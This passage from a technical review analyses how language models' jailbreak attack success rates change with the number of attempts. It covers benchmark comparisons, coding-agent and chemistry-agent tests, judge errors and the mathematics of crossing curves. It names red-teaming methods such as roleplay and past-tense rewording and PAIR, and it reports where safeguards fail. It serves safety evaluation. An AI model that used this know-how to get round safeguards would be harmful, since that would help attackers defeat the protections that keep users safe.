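| Same, with probes | 12.80% → 36/40 | 34.09% → 39/40 | 18.21% → 40/40 | 15.76% → 35/40 |
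| Computer use | 0.07% → 2/14 | 2.50% → 6/14 | 0.18% → 1/14 | 2.25% → 4/14 |
| Same, with probes | 0.07% → 2/14 | 1.93% → 5/14 | 0.18% → 1/14 | 1.46% → 4/14 |
| Browser | 2.64% → 10/110 | 6.04% → 18/110 | 2.09% → 7/110 | 0.28% → 2/110 |
| Same, with auto mode | 0% → 0/110 | 0.09% → 1/110 | 0% → 0/110 | 0% → 0/110 |

The table allows 48 comparisons between two models. The order stays the same in 39 and reverses in four, and the models tie at the larger number of attempts in the other five. Each of the four reversals depends on a single scenario. Including the runs with thinking switched off adds three more reversals, each of which depends on one or two scenarios.

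The computer-use swap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 depends on only seven successful attacks. Two of 2,800 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 and five against Opus 5, so Fable 5.1 looks better per attempt. But all five successes against Opus 5 came in one scenario, while the two against Fable 5.1 came in two different scenarios, so Opus 5 looks better after 200 attempts. Anthropic attributes the difference between two and five successes to noise.

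Opus 5 and Fable 5 also swap places in coding. With probes on, Opus 5 is 16 points better per attempt, which makes this swap look more serious, but after 200 attempts Shade had broken all 40 scenarios on Opus 5 and 39 on Fable 5, leaving hardly any room for a difference. Against the stronger attacker, ASR@1 ranges from 13% to 91% across the models and safeguards in the table, while the number of broken scenarios ranges only from 35 to 40. A single attempt therefore separates these models better than 200 do. The opposite happened with the defended Llama models, where single attempts hid large differences.

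Changing the attacker affects the order much more than changing the number of attempts. The first version of Shade succeeds more often per attempt against Fable 5.1 (9.3%) than against Opus 5 (2.7%), but the stronger version succeeds far less often against Fable 5.1 (56.9%) than against Opus 5 (90.9%). The order after 200 attempts also reverses. The first version breaks Fable 5.1 in 31 scenarios and Opus 5 in 27, while the stronger version breaks Fable 5.1 in 38 and Opus 5 in 40.

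The fallback distorts these results too. Under the first attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests to Fable 5.1 and 99% of those to Fable 5, so comparing the two Fable models is close to comparing Opus 4.8 with itself. Opus 4.8 also answered 57% of the requests to Opus 5, but none of those to Sonnet 5.

### Four runs of the same coding task

Gray Swan's attackers can try something new each time. A tester can also restart the same task unchanged to see whether the agent behaves the same way. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) did this with 11 models and 212 coding tasks, each containing a danger either in the user's request or in material such as a project file. It ran the models in up to five harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and working instructions, and kept four runs for every combination of task, model and harness.

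After each run, programs check whether a specified harm occurred, such as a secret reaching an outside server, so no language model has to judge the outcome. Because an agent could avoid harm by being too weak to finish the task, the researchers count a task only if the agent completes a harmless version of it in each of four additional runs.

The table's last column, calculated from the published counts, gives the share of task and harness combinations where harm occurred in some but not all of the four runs.

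| Model | ASR@1 | ASR@2 | ASR@3 | ASR@4 | Mixed outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 16.6% | 20.9% | 23.3% | 25.0% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.1% | 22.4% | 24.2% | 25.4% | 12% |
| Kimi-K3 | 28.6% | 34.3% | 37.2% | 39.0% | 21% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 32.7% | 38.6% | 41.7% | 43.7% | 21% |
| GLM-5.3 | 37.5% | 43.2% | 46.0% | 47.6% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% | 54.3% | 55.7% | 56.6% | 12% |
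| GPT-5.6-Sol | 52.0% | 56.3% | 58.2% | 59.6% | 16% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 59.0% | 67.1% | 71.2% | 73.8% | 30% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59.9% | 64.1% | 66.1% | 67.4% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.1% | 84.3% | 86.2% | 87.3% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 86.3% | 91.6% | 93.3% | 94.4% | 20% |

Over all combinations, ASR rises only slightly with more runs, from 46.0% with one to 51.0%, 53.4% and 55.0% with two, three and four. If every task had a 46% chance of ending in harm on every run, ASR@4 would be about 91%. The actual figure is much lower because a given agent usually gets the same outcome each time it runs a given task. No run caused harm in 45% of the combinations, all four did in 37%, and the results were mixed in the other 18%. In these data, extra runs can raise the ASR only through the mixed group.

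Four runs without harm don't show that a task is safe, however. An agent that causes harm in 1% of runs will get through four runs without causing any 96% of the time. The repeated runs also differ only by chance, because nobody rewrites the trap when it fails. An attacker who can change the wording may elicit much more harm.

The order holds for every pair except GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.7-Max, or 54 of the 55 pairs. Qwen3.7-Max's ASR is 0.9 points lower after one run, but GPT-5.5's is lower after two runs and 6.4 points lower after four. The order changes because Qwen3.7-Max has twice as many mixed outcomes (last column). Its harmful runs are spread over more tasks, so repeated runs find more tasks on which it can cause harm.

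It is safest to treat the two models as about level after one run, with GPT-5.5 clearly ahead after four. GPT-5.5 leads after four runs in each of the four harnesses that both models used. Qwen3.7-Max's 0.9-point lead after one run is less certain, because it is about as large as either model's variation from run to run, and because the Qwen average includes a fifth harness that GPT-5.5 did not use.

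Feng, Xiong and colleagues also compare the models' rankings in four separate runs, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. The means and standard deviations they report imply that the correlation is at least 0.98 for all six pairs of runs. With four runs, no single run can be more than 1.5 standard deviations from the mean, so only two pairs of neighbouring models could change places between runs: Opus 4.6 with GPT-5.6-Sol, and Qwen3.7-Max with GPT-5.5. If both pairs changed places, the correlation would still be 0.98. The ranking from one run is therefore highly repeatable, but it would put Qwen3.7-Max next to GPT-5.5 without showing that the two separate later.

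The choice of harness can change a model's ASR much more than three extra runs can. GLM-5.3 has an ASR@4 of 28.4% in the simple Mini-SWE-agent harness and 77.0% in OpenAI's Codex. GPT-5.5 has 68.4% and 70.4% respectively, so GLM-5.3 is much safer than GPT-5.5 in Mini-SWE-agent but less safe in Codex.

### GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 in chemistry agents

Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, tested four OpenAI models on 50 harmful chemistry requests, both without a harness and inside five scientific harnesses. They sent each request directly, as a roleplay, and reworded in the past tense. They sampled three responses each time and used GPT-5.5 to judge them. The mean success rate of the three runs estimates ASR@1, and the share of requests with at least one success gives ASR@3. The table shows how each success rate, in percent, changes from one attempt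 to three.

| System | Direct, GPT-5.2 | Direct, GPT-5.5 | Roleplay, GPT-5.2 | Roleplay, GPT-5.5 | Past tense, GPT-5.2 | Past tense, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 1.3 → 2 | 3.3 → 4 | 7.3 → 12 | 14.7 → 20 | 8.0 → 16 | 14.0 → 26 |
| CACTUS | 1.3 → 4 | 6.7 → 8 | 5.3 → 14 | 17.3 → 24 | 0.7 → 2 | 11.3 → 16 |
| ChemToolAgent | 15.3 → 20 | 4.7 → 8 | 28.0 → 36 | 18.0 → 28 | 24.0 → 32 | 20.0 → 32 |
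| Biomni | 16.0 → 24 | 10.7 → 14 | 20.7 → 28 | 22.0 → 34 | 22.7 → 36 | 29.3 → 40 |
| STELLA | 0.7 → 2 | 4.0 → 4 | 5.3 → 8 | 13.3 → 18 | 9.3 → 16 | 16.7 → 26 |
| DrugAgent | 50.0 → 72 | 40.0 → 50 | 46.0 → 64 | 40.7 → 52 | 35.3 → 58 | 38.7 → 50 |

GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 keep their order in 16 of the 18 comparisons and tie in one. They switch places only in DrugAgent with past-tense requests, where GPT-5.2 is 3.4 points better with one attempt and 8 points worse with three. The 3.4-point gap means little because GPT-5.2's three runs had attack success rates of 50%, 30% and 26%. The 8-point gap is four requests out of 50.

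Adding the other two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-6-Luna, gives 108 comparisons. The order stays the same in 99 and reverses in three. In the other six, the models being compared are tied at one or both attempt budgets. The two additional reversals are between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6-Luna, and in each the models differ by one request after three attempts.

Putting a model in a harness can also lower its ASR on one attempt but raise it on several. With past-tense requests, GPT-5.6-Luna has a lower ASR in the STELLA harness than alone on one attempt (22.7% against 26.7%), but a higher one on three (40% against 36%). Lee and colleagues cite this case as a reason to use one measure throughout.

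Again, the kind of attack makes a bigger difference than the number of attempts. Without a harness, GPT-5.2 is safer than GPT-5.5 in all three forms of the test, at both one and three attempts. But under the adaptive attack PAIR, GPT-5.2 has an ASR of 56% and GPT-5.5 has 2%.

### What these budgets can show about thousands of attempts

None of these comparisons goes beyond 200 attempts, and most stop at 15 or fewer. If each attempt in a scenario has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 0.3% after three attempts, 1.5% after 15, about 10% after 100 and 63% after 1,000. Two models could differ greatly in how many such scenarios they have and still get similar results in every test with few attempts. Even a test with 200 attempts would have missed the only change in order among the commercial models tested by Hughes and colleagues, because GPT-4o-mini overtook Claude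 3 Opus somewhere between 250 and 500 attempts.

A budget curve never falls, so a model's ASR at 15 attempts sets a minimum for its ASR at 1,000, but no useful maximum. Against a longer attack of the same kind, Gemini 3.7 Flash would have an ASR of at least 9.2%, and Fable 5.1 at least 1.0%. Fable 5.1 could still end up with the higher ASR, although its ASR would have to rise much more than Gemini's. Gray Swan's benchmark can't currently show which would be higher at 1,000 attempts, because it has on average only about 49 different attacks per scenario.

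The coding tests with the stronger Shade attacker have the opposite problem. Opus 5 and Fable 5 without probes had both failed in all 40 scenarios by the 200th attempt, so thousands more attempts would not help compare them. Telling them apart at that many attempts would require harder scenarios.

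## Why can two attack-success curves cross?

A model with a low ASR after one attempt may be slightly vulnerable on every request, or very vulnerable on a few requests and almost immune on the rest. The two cases can have the same ASR after one attempt per request, but after a hundred attempts ASR can be much higher in the first case, because many more requests can eventually succeed. This difference alone can make one model's ASR overtake another's, even if the models and the attack don't change.

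### What one attempt measures and what many attempts measure

ASR@N is one minus the average chance that all N attempts on a request fail:

ASR@N = 1 − E[(1 − p)^N],

where p is the chance that one attempt on a request succeeds and E means the average over all requests. If a tester uses the same attack, judge and requests on two models, the models can differ only in their values of p. The list of these values determines the whole budget curve, and it makes no difference which request has which value.

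When N = 1, the formula reduces to E[p], the mean of the list, so any two lists with the same mean give the same ASR@1.

At larger N, an attacker's chance of success on a request depends on how p compares with 1/N. With 100 attempts, the attacker has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once on a request with p = 3%, 63% if p = 1%, and 10% if p = 0.1%. ASR@100 is therefore close to the share of requests with p above about 1%, and ASR@10,000 to the share with p above about 0.01%. As N grows, the ASR depends more on the hard tail, the requests with p close to zero.

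Suppose model A has p = 2% on every request, while model B has p = 50% on a tenth of the requests and 0.01% on the rest.

| Attempts (N) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 9.7% |
| 6 | 11.4% | 9.9% |
| 100 | 86.7% | 10.9% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 18.6% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 66.9% |

Model A looks safer than Model B up to five attempts and less safe from the sixth. The attacker breaks nearly all the requests that B resists weakly within the first few attempts. B resists the rest strongly, so its attack success rate (ASR) then rises little until the number of attempts reaches the thousands. A resists every request moderately, so its ASR keeps climbing.

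B's ASR also approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows, because none of its p values is exactly zero. Feng and colleagues consider the case where some p values are zero, for example because a filter always blocks certain requests. If a share π of the requests has p = 0, the ASR can never exceed 1 − π. If p were 0 for nine tenths of the requests, B's curve would level off at 10%.

The reversal between Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 in the computer-use tests was a small, real example of this effect, because all the successful attacks on Opus 5 occurred in a single scenario.

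### When the order can't change

Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, studied models that solve mathematical problems. The formula is the same there, except that a success is a correct answer instead of a jailbreak. They rewrite it in a form that shows which requests matter at each N. Let G(t) be the share of requests with p of at least t. Then

ASR@N = ∫₀¹ N(1 − t)^(N−1) G(t) dt.

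This is a weighted average of G over all thresholds t from 0 to 1. When N = 1, every threshold has the same weight. As N grows, more of the weight falls on thresholds near zero. Thresholds below 5% carry 5% of the weight at N = 1, 40% at N = 10 and 99.4% at N = 100.

The weights are never negative, so if one model's G is at or below the other's at every threshold, its ASR is at or below the other's at every N, and the two curves can't cross. Statisticians call this relation between the two distributions first-order stochastic dominance.

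Suppose we sort each model's values of p from lowest to highest and compare the two lists position by position. If one model's value is never higher than the other's, the curves never cross, even if the models are weak on different requests. A defence that halves p on every request meets this condition, as does one that lowers p on some requests and leaves it unchanged on the others. A defence that lowers p a lot on most requests but raises it on a few may not.

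Two models can fail the test without their curves crossing. Dragoi and colleagues give the example of one model with p = 50% on every problem and another with p = 100% on half of the problems and 0% on the rest. This pair fails because neither list is at or below the other throughout. Both models start at 50%, but the first reaches 75% after two attempts and 99.9% after ten, while the second stays at 50%.

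This is an extreme case of a general pattern. Suppose two models have the same mean p, but the second differs from the first in that some of its high values are higher and some of its low values are lower. The second model then has a lower ASR at every N above 1, because 1 − (1 − p)^N flattens as p rises. Raising p for an easy request therefore increases the ASR less than lowering p by the same amount for a hard request reduces it.

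GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.7-Max came close to this in the repeated coding tasks. Their ASRs were almost equal after one run, but GPT-5.5's harmful runs occurred in fewer tasks, so its ASR was clearly lower after four. Equal ASRs after one attempt are therefore weak evidence that two models are equally safe. If anything, their curves are likely to separate with more attempts.

### How many times can two curves cross?

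Two budget curves cannot cross more often than the two distributions of p do. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) proves this for models before and after a kind of training, but the proof works for any two models.

Applying it means plotting, for each model, the share of requests with p at or below t as t goes from 0 to 1, which is the cumulative distribution of p. Between t = 0.01% and t = 2%, Model B's share is 90% and Model A's is zero. Between 2% and 50%, Model A's share is 100% and Model B's is still 90%. The order of the two shares reverses only once, at 2%, so the budget curves can cross only once, which they do between the fifth and sixth attempts.

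The result relies on a theorem of Samuel Karlin about the "variation-diminishing" property of certain weighted averages. As *The EM Algorithm is Adaptively-Optimal for Unbalanced Symmetric Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) states it, averaging a function with weights of this type can remove changes of sign but can't add any. Here the function is the difference between the two cumulative distributions, and the weighted average for each N is the difference between the two ASRs at that N. The weights (1 − t)^(N−1) are of the right type because substituting s = −log(1 − t) turns them into the exponentials e^(−(N−1)s).

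*Perturbed interpolation formulae and applications* (2020) gives a short proof for exponential weights. If the difference between the distributions never changes sign, its weighted average can't be zero, so the curves don't cross. If the difference does change sign, say at s₀, the proof multiplies the weighted average by e^((N−1)s₀), which is always positive and so leaves the crossings where they were. Taking the slope with respect to N then multiplies the original difference by (s₀ − s), which also changes sign at s₀, so the two changes cancel. The slope is therefore a weighted average of a function with one fewer sign change. Between any two zeros of a smooth curve, its slope must be zero somewhere, so the curve has at most one more zero than its slope does. Repeating the step until no sign changes are left shows that the curves cross at most as many times as the difference changes sign.

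Real test sets contain a finite number of requests, which allows a simpler limit on the number of crossings. It comes from a generalised version of Descartes' rule of signs, which *Gårding's Theorem for Posynomials* (2026) proves for finite sums. If the p values of both models are listed together from smallest to largest, each labelled with its model, the curves can meet at most as many times as the label changes. One of these meetings is always at N = 0, where both ASRs are zero. For A and B the list reads B, A, B, which has two changes and so allows at most one crossing after N = 0. In a test set with hundreds of requests, the labels may alternate dozens of times, and then comparing the cumulative distributions gives a much tighter limit.

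More than one crossing is possible. Liu proves that the limit can be reached for any number, and constructs pairs of curves with one to six crossings. A test set of only four requests is enough for three:

| Request | First model's p | Second model's p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 2 | 1% | 2% |
| 3 | 10% | 5% |
| 4 | 50% | 60% |

The second model's ASR is higher after one attempt (16.8% against 15.3%), lower after five (32.9% against 35.8%), higher again after 50 (64.6% against 61.0%) and lower again after 1,000 (84.8% against 90.8%). Each request has the most influence when N is near 1/p, so a different request determines which model has the higher ASR at each of these values of N.

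This example also shows that one of Liu's corollaries is wrong as stated. Liu writes that the curves can cross at most once if the requests have the same order of difficulty for both models. Here the order is the same, with request 1 the hardest and request 4 the easiest, but the curves cross three times. For a single crossing, the sorted lists of p must change places only once, with one model stronger on all the harder requests and weaker on all the easier ones.

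Crossings like these are well known outside safety research. Liu studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. The trained model usually solves more problems on the first try, but the original model often overtakes it when both get many tries. Liu explains this by treating a model as a mixture of strategies that share a fixed amount of probability. Training moves probability towards strategies that work on many problems, so a problem that can only be solved by a strategy that works on few becomes harder. If that problem was already among the hardest, the tail of very hard problems gets heavier.

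Liu's theorem concerns rewards for correct answers, so it doesn't show that safety training works the same way, by blocking the common routes to a harmful answer and leaving rare ones open. The theorem also assumes that only strategies with below-average success cover the hardest problems. Without that assumption, some problem may still get harder without the curves crossing.

### Two models with smoother distributions

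Models A and B are artificial, since no real model has only one or two values of p. Feng and colleagues instead assume that the values follow a Beta distribution, which ranges from 0 to 1 and whose shape is set by two parameters, α and β. Its mean, α/(α + β), equals ASR@1. Near p = 0, the density of requests is proportional to p^(α−1), so a smaller α means a heavier hard tail.

Call a request unbroken if no attempt on it has succeeded yet. Under a Beta distribution, the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts is a product of N fractions:

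1 − ASR@N = β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + N − 1)/(α + β + N − 1).

Each fraction is the share of the remaining requests that survive one more attempt. The first attempt breaks α/(α + β) of all requests, and the attempt after the jth breaks α/(α + β + j) of those that are left. This rate falls as j grows because the easy requests go first, which leaves the attacker with harder and harder ones. When N is large, the product is close to

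1 − ASR@N ≈ [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] N^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to numbers that aren't whole.

Let Model C have α = 0.3 and β = 2.7, and let Model D have α = 1 and β = 19. The product simplifies to 19/(19 + N) for Model D.

| Attempts (N) | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 39.1% | 34.5% |
| 16 | 45.9% | 45.7% |
| 17 | 46.8% | 47.2% |
| 100 | 67.7% | 84.0% |
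| 1,000 | 83.7% | 98.1% |

D looks twice as safe as C after one attempt, which breaks 5% of requests for D and 10% for C. But after 100 attempts, D has half as many unbroken requests as C. By the 17th attempt, the success rate on the remaining requests has fallen to 1.6% for C and 2.8% for D. C has more easily broken requests and also more that are very hard to break, so any single summary number has to give more weight to one group or the other.

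C and D can't cross again. The densities of two Beta distributions can meet at most twice, so their cumulative distributions can cross at most once, and so can the budget curves. Curves can cross repeatedly only if at least one list of p doesn't follow a Beta distribution, as in the example with four requests.

The large-N formula can give the wrong crossing point. For C and D, it puts the crossing at about 46 attempts, but the curves actually cross between 16 and 17. The formula is accurate only when N is much larger than β, which is 19 for D. Feng and colleagues correct the formula for small N by replacing N with N + β + (α − 1)/2, which makes it exact for D.

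They also misdescribe the effect of α, writing in a passage on how many attempts an attacker needs that when α is small, "adversarial risk amplifies rapidly with N". By their own formula, it grows slowly. At large N, doubling the number of attempts multiplies the share of unbroken requests by 2^(−α), which is 0.81 for α = 0.3 and 0.5 for α = 1. A small α means that many requests are very hard to break, and extra attempts on those requests achieve little.

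### A probable crossing between GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B

Feng and colleagues fitted Beta distributions to their data, and one pair of fits looks a lot like C and D. Under random text variation, with HarmBench's classifier as the judge, the fit for GPT-4.1-mini has α = 0.37 and β = 2.14, and the fit for Llama 3.1 8B has α = 0.81 and β = 14.31.

These numbers imply an ASR@1 of about 15% for GPT-4.1-mini and 5% for Llama 3.1, a crossing after roughly 50 attempts, and ASRs of 90% and 97% at N = 1,000. The measured ASRs at that point are 92.6% and 97.6%, so the fits are a little low but rank the two models correctly.

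Llama 3.1 and GPT-4.1-mini kept their order in the earlier comparison of published figures, which covered only N = 484 and N = 1,000, both well past the likely crossing. A tester who made one attempt per request would probably have found Llama 3.1 about three times as safe as GPT-4.1-mini. This reversal is larger than most of those measured directly, but the evidence for the order before the crossing comes from fitted curves.

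Both fits passed the paper's statistical checks, as did nine of the 12 combinations of attack, model and judge tested. But a fit can still be wrong about a crossing. When a language-model judge scores the same two models, the fitted curves cross before 300 attempts, yet in the measurements GPT-4.1-mini still has the higher ASR at N = 1,000 (88.6% against 88.0%). When two curves run close together, a small error in the fit can move the crossing a long way or produce a false one.

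### Why the average falls more slowly than any single request

The straight lines that Hughes and colleagues found on logarithmic scales may seem surprising, because the chance that every attempt on a single request fails shrinks exponentially. If that chance is 10% after 50 attempts, it is 1% after 100 and 0.01% after 200. Over a whole test set, though, the gap between the ASR and 100% shrinks much more slowly, roughly as a power of N.

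*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* explains how the chance that any one request stays unbroken can fall exponentially with the number of attempts, while the unbroken share of all requests falls only as a power law. After N attempts, the unbroken requests are mainly those whose per-attempt success probability p is below about 1/N. If the share of requests with p below some small value x is proportional to x^b, then the unbroken share is roughly proportional to (1/N)^b, or N^(−b), which is a power law. The overall decline is slower because, at any N, there are still harder requests that N attempts are unlikely to break.

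The paper proves this in both directions. If the density of requests near p = 0 behaves like C·p^(b−1), where C is a constant, then at large N

−log(ASR@N) ≈ C · Γ(b) · N^(−b).

Conversely, under mild technical conditions, a power law with exponent b appears only if the density near zero has this form. The Beta distribution, for example, has this form with b = α. A uniform distribution of p from zero to some maximum gives b = 1, and a distribution whose minimum is above zero gives no power law.

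The slope b in the formula of Hughes and colleagues therefore measures the hard tail, and a flatter line means a heavier tail. If two models really follow power laws with different slopes, the one with the flatter line must eventually have the lower ASR, wherever the two started, though this may take more attempts than anyone will ever make.

The researchers tested the explanation on data from Hughes and colleagues. For each request, −log(ASR) fell exponentially with N, as expected. For most models the average followed a power law, and the values of p had the heavy tail the theorem requires.

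Llama 3 8B was the exception, with an ASR that approached 100% faster than any power law allows. The attack succeeded on every request within the permitted number of attempts, so this model had no heavy tail of very hard requests to slow the rise in its average ASR. If the hardest request in a test set has a 1% chance of success per attempt, the expected share of requests still unbroken after 1,000 attempts is at most about 0.004%. Such a model will eventually have a higher ASR than any model with a heavy tail, even if it looked much safer at first.

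The paper offers two conjectures about why the tail has this shape. People who build benchmarks may choose tasks with a wide spread of difficulty, and researchers may be more likely to notice and report a neat power law than an untidy curve. If the first conjecture is right, the slope depends partly on which requests the benchmark includes, so a different test set could change whether and where two models' curves cross.

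### Barriers with different spreads

Biroli's model, borrowed from physics, treats a harmful response as a particle escaping from a valley and a safe response as the particle staying there. The particle escapes if random motion gives it enough energy to cross a barrier, and the chance of this falls exponentially with the barrier's height. For each variation of a request, the barrier has one part that is fixed for the request and another that differs between variations and matters less at a higher temperature setting.

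With one response per variation, only the average over variations affects the ASR, so each request has a single effective barrier E, defined by

p = e^(−E).

A barrier E of 3 corresponds to p = 5%, 4.6 to p = 1% and 6.9 to p = 0.1%. After N attempts, the attacker has probably succeeded wherever E is below the natural logarithm of N. Multiplying the number of attempts by ten raises this threshold by 2.3.

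Biroli finds that the effective barriers are close to normally distributed over the requests, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If two models have the same μ but different σ, the one with the larger σ has more low barriers, on which an attacker succeeds almost at once, and more very high ones, which take thousands of attempts to overcome. It is therefore weaker at small N and stronger at large N, so the two curves cross.

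The fits for two open models show the pattern. Qwen2.5-3B has a mean barrier of 3.07 and a spread of 0.55, so about two thirds of its requests have p between 2.7% and 8%. Llama 3.1 8B has a slightly lower mean of 2.75 but a spread of 1.89, so about two thirds of its requests have p between 1% and 42%. The table gives the ASRs calculated from these numbers, assuming the barriers are exactly normally distributed and p can't exceed 100%.

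| Attempts (N) | Qwen2.5-3B (narrow spread) | Llama 3.1 8B (wide spread) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 5% | about 20% |
| 10 | about 40% | about 52% |
| 100 | about 97% | about 86% |

The curves cross between 20 and 25 attempts. Two normal distributions with different spreads change places exactly once, so this is the only crossing.

These figures illustrate how much the spread matters when the mean barriers are similar, but they can't be used to rank Qwen and Llama, because Biroli attacked the two models with different strengths. The attack added random noise to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model. Biroli adjusted the noise for each model so that the model's median p fell between 1% and 5%, which resulted in a noise level of 0.048 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.015 for Llama 3.1.

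The spread also depends on the attack. When Biroli raised the noise on Qwen2.5-3B from 0.024 to 0.076, the mean barrier fell from 6.77 to 3.18 and the spread from 1.60 to 0.55, so the stronger attack made the barriers both lower and more alike. Each attack gives each model different p values, so two models' curves may cross under one attack but not another. This may help explain why Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.1 8B changed places under one attack but not under others.

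Biroli suggests that defenders who worry about very large N should welcome a wide spread of barriers, even if a few of them are low. This follows from the mathematics, but it assumes that all requests are equally important. If the most dangerous requests have the low barriers, an attacker needs only a few attempts to do the worst damage, even when ASR@10,000 is low.

### Power laws, bending curves and the last request

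Biroli and the power-law account differ on the shape of the hard tail. If the barriers are normally distributed, fewer requests have extremely small p than any power law requires, so the curve bends downwards on logarithmic scales instead of staying straight. For Qwen2.5-3B, Biroli measured a slope of 0.1 at N = 2 and more than 2 at N between 100 and 1,000, with no sign of levelling off.

If the slopes keep changing, extending two straight lines may predict a crossing at the wrong N, or one that never happens. In Biroli's model, the slope also rises faster for an AI model with a narrow spread. Two AI models with equal slopes at N = 100 may therefore have quite different slopes at N = 10,000.

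Neither account holds at very large N on a real test set, because the number of requests is finite. Once N is well above 1/p for the hardest request, that request accounts for nearly all of the remaining unbroken share. With 400 requests, the share is then close to (1 − p)^N/400, with the same p, and the curve becomes a plain exponential. Biroli argues that the sudden speeding-up other researchers reported at large N comes from the test set's size, not from a change in how the models behave.

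The number of attempts needed to reach this stage depends heavily on the judge. For Qwen2.5-3B and 400 AdvBench requests, it was about 100 with a lenient judge. With the stricter HarmBench classifier, it was more than the 10,000 attempts Biroli made, and the fitted model predicts about 20,000.

Beyond that point, the model with the single hardest request has the lower ASR. Removing that one request from the test set could reverse the order.

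## How can a false reversal arise?

Two measured curves can cross even when the true curves don't. The judge may make mistakes, the models may have faced different versions of the attack, the repeated attempts may all have been copies of one attempt, or the test set may be too small to tell the models apart. Some of these errors grow with the number of attempts, so they can look like a real reversal.

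### Judge errors add up over attempts

Suppose a model never produces anything harmful, but the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of its responses. If these errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or 63%. The model's measured ASR@1,000 is therefore 63%, although its true ASR is zero. With one attempt per request, the measured ASR would be only 0.1%.

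The problem is worst for hard requests. If the judge catches a share s of harmful responses and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, it flags an attempt with probability

q = s·p + f·(1 − p).

When p is far below f, nearly every flag is false. For a request with p = 0.01% and a judge that misses no successful attacks but has f = 0.1%, the attacker's true chance of success in 1,000 attempts is 9.5%, while the measured chance is 67%. The hard tail largely determines ASR at large N, and the judge's verdicts are least reliable there.

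A false reversal can arise when the judge has a higher false-positive rate on the safer model. Suppose an attacker always breaks Model E on 10% of requests and Model F on 20%, and never breaks either on the rest. E is then safer at every N. But if the judge's false-positive rate per attempt is 0.1% on E and 0.01% on F, E's measured ASR overtakes F's at the 131st attempt. By the 1,000th, measured ASR is 67% for E and 28% for F.

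A tenfold difference is plausible. Biroli fitted the false-positive rate of one judge, Granite Guardian, along with the rest of the barrier model, and estimated it at about 0.3% for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.01% for Qwen2.5-7B. Over 1,000 attempts, errors at those rates would by themselves cause 95% of requests to be marked as broken for the smaller model and 10% for the larger. However, the fit assumes that errors are equally likely on every request, and real errors cluster. If they all fell on a tenth of the requests, they could add at most ten percentage points to the share marked as broken.

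### What a check by hand finds

Biroli also labelled 500 responses from Qwen2.5-3B by hand, without seeing the judges' verdicts, and set aside 37 as unclear. Only 14% of the responses that Granite flagged were harmful (95% interval 9% to 23%), compared with 79% for the HarmBench classifier (70% to 86%). But Granite caught 85% of the harmful responses that at least one of the two judges flagged, while HarmBench caught 30%.

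On the 20 hardest requests, only two of the 97 responses that Granite alone had flagged were harmful. Granite wrongly flagged about 1.4% of all responses to these requests. At that rate, false flags alone would mark a request as broken within 100 attempts about three times in four. The top of this model's budget curve under Granite therefore reflects Granite's errors more than the model's behavior.

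The audit also found harm that both judges had missed, in three of 96 responses. Both judges had passed 3.8 million of the four million responses in the experiment. If the same share of those were harmful, the judges missed about 120,000 harmful responses and caught about 29,000. The estimate depends on only three responses, but even the low end of its interval is about 40,000 missed responses. Testers who check only the flagged responses can remove false positives, but they can't find the harmful responses that the judges missed.

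Judges that agree when each request is tried once can disagree widely when it is tried many times. When Nguyen and colleagues sent unaltered requests to Llama 2 once each, the ASR was 0% under all three of their judges. With 100 responses per request, the ASR was the 50% mentioned earlier under their language-model judge, 80% under a trained classifier, and 100% under a list of refusal phrases. Some of the responses without a refusal phrase were incoherent text containing words from the request.

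*Depth, Not Breadth* reports a ranking that is stable under one judge but reverses under another. The researchers attacked models protected by SAGE, a defence that instructs the model to assess a request before answering it. They made 100 attempts on each of 100 requests and had two judges score the same stored responses. GPT-5-mini checked whether the response completed the harmful task. WildGuard, a safety classifier, tends to flag a response that merely repeats the harmful request.

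| Judge | Qwen2.5-7B, ASR@1 → ASR@100 | Gemma 2 9B, ASR@1 → ASR@100 | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 1.8% → 22% | 0.2% → 15% | holds |
| WildGuard | 1.2% → 12% | 0.3% → 25% | reverses |

Both rows use the same models, attack, requests and responses, so the difference must come from the judge. GPT-5-mini is probably the more accurate judge, but the ranking it produces isn't certain either. Its labels agreed fairly well with one researcher's on 100 responses (a kappa of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement), but none of those responses came from repeated attempts. And when the team repeated the Gemma test, ASR@100 was 8% instead of 15%.

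Technical failures can also make a model look safer than it is. HarmBench's evaluation code scores a response as safe if the call to the judge fails, so an outage during one model's test lowers that model's ASR without an error message. The team therefore checked that every test had produced the expected 10,000 verdicts.

### Searches that stop at the first success

Testers often stop attacking a request once the judge reports a success, which saves money but can distort the curve in three ways.

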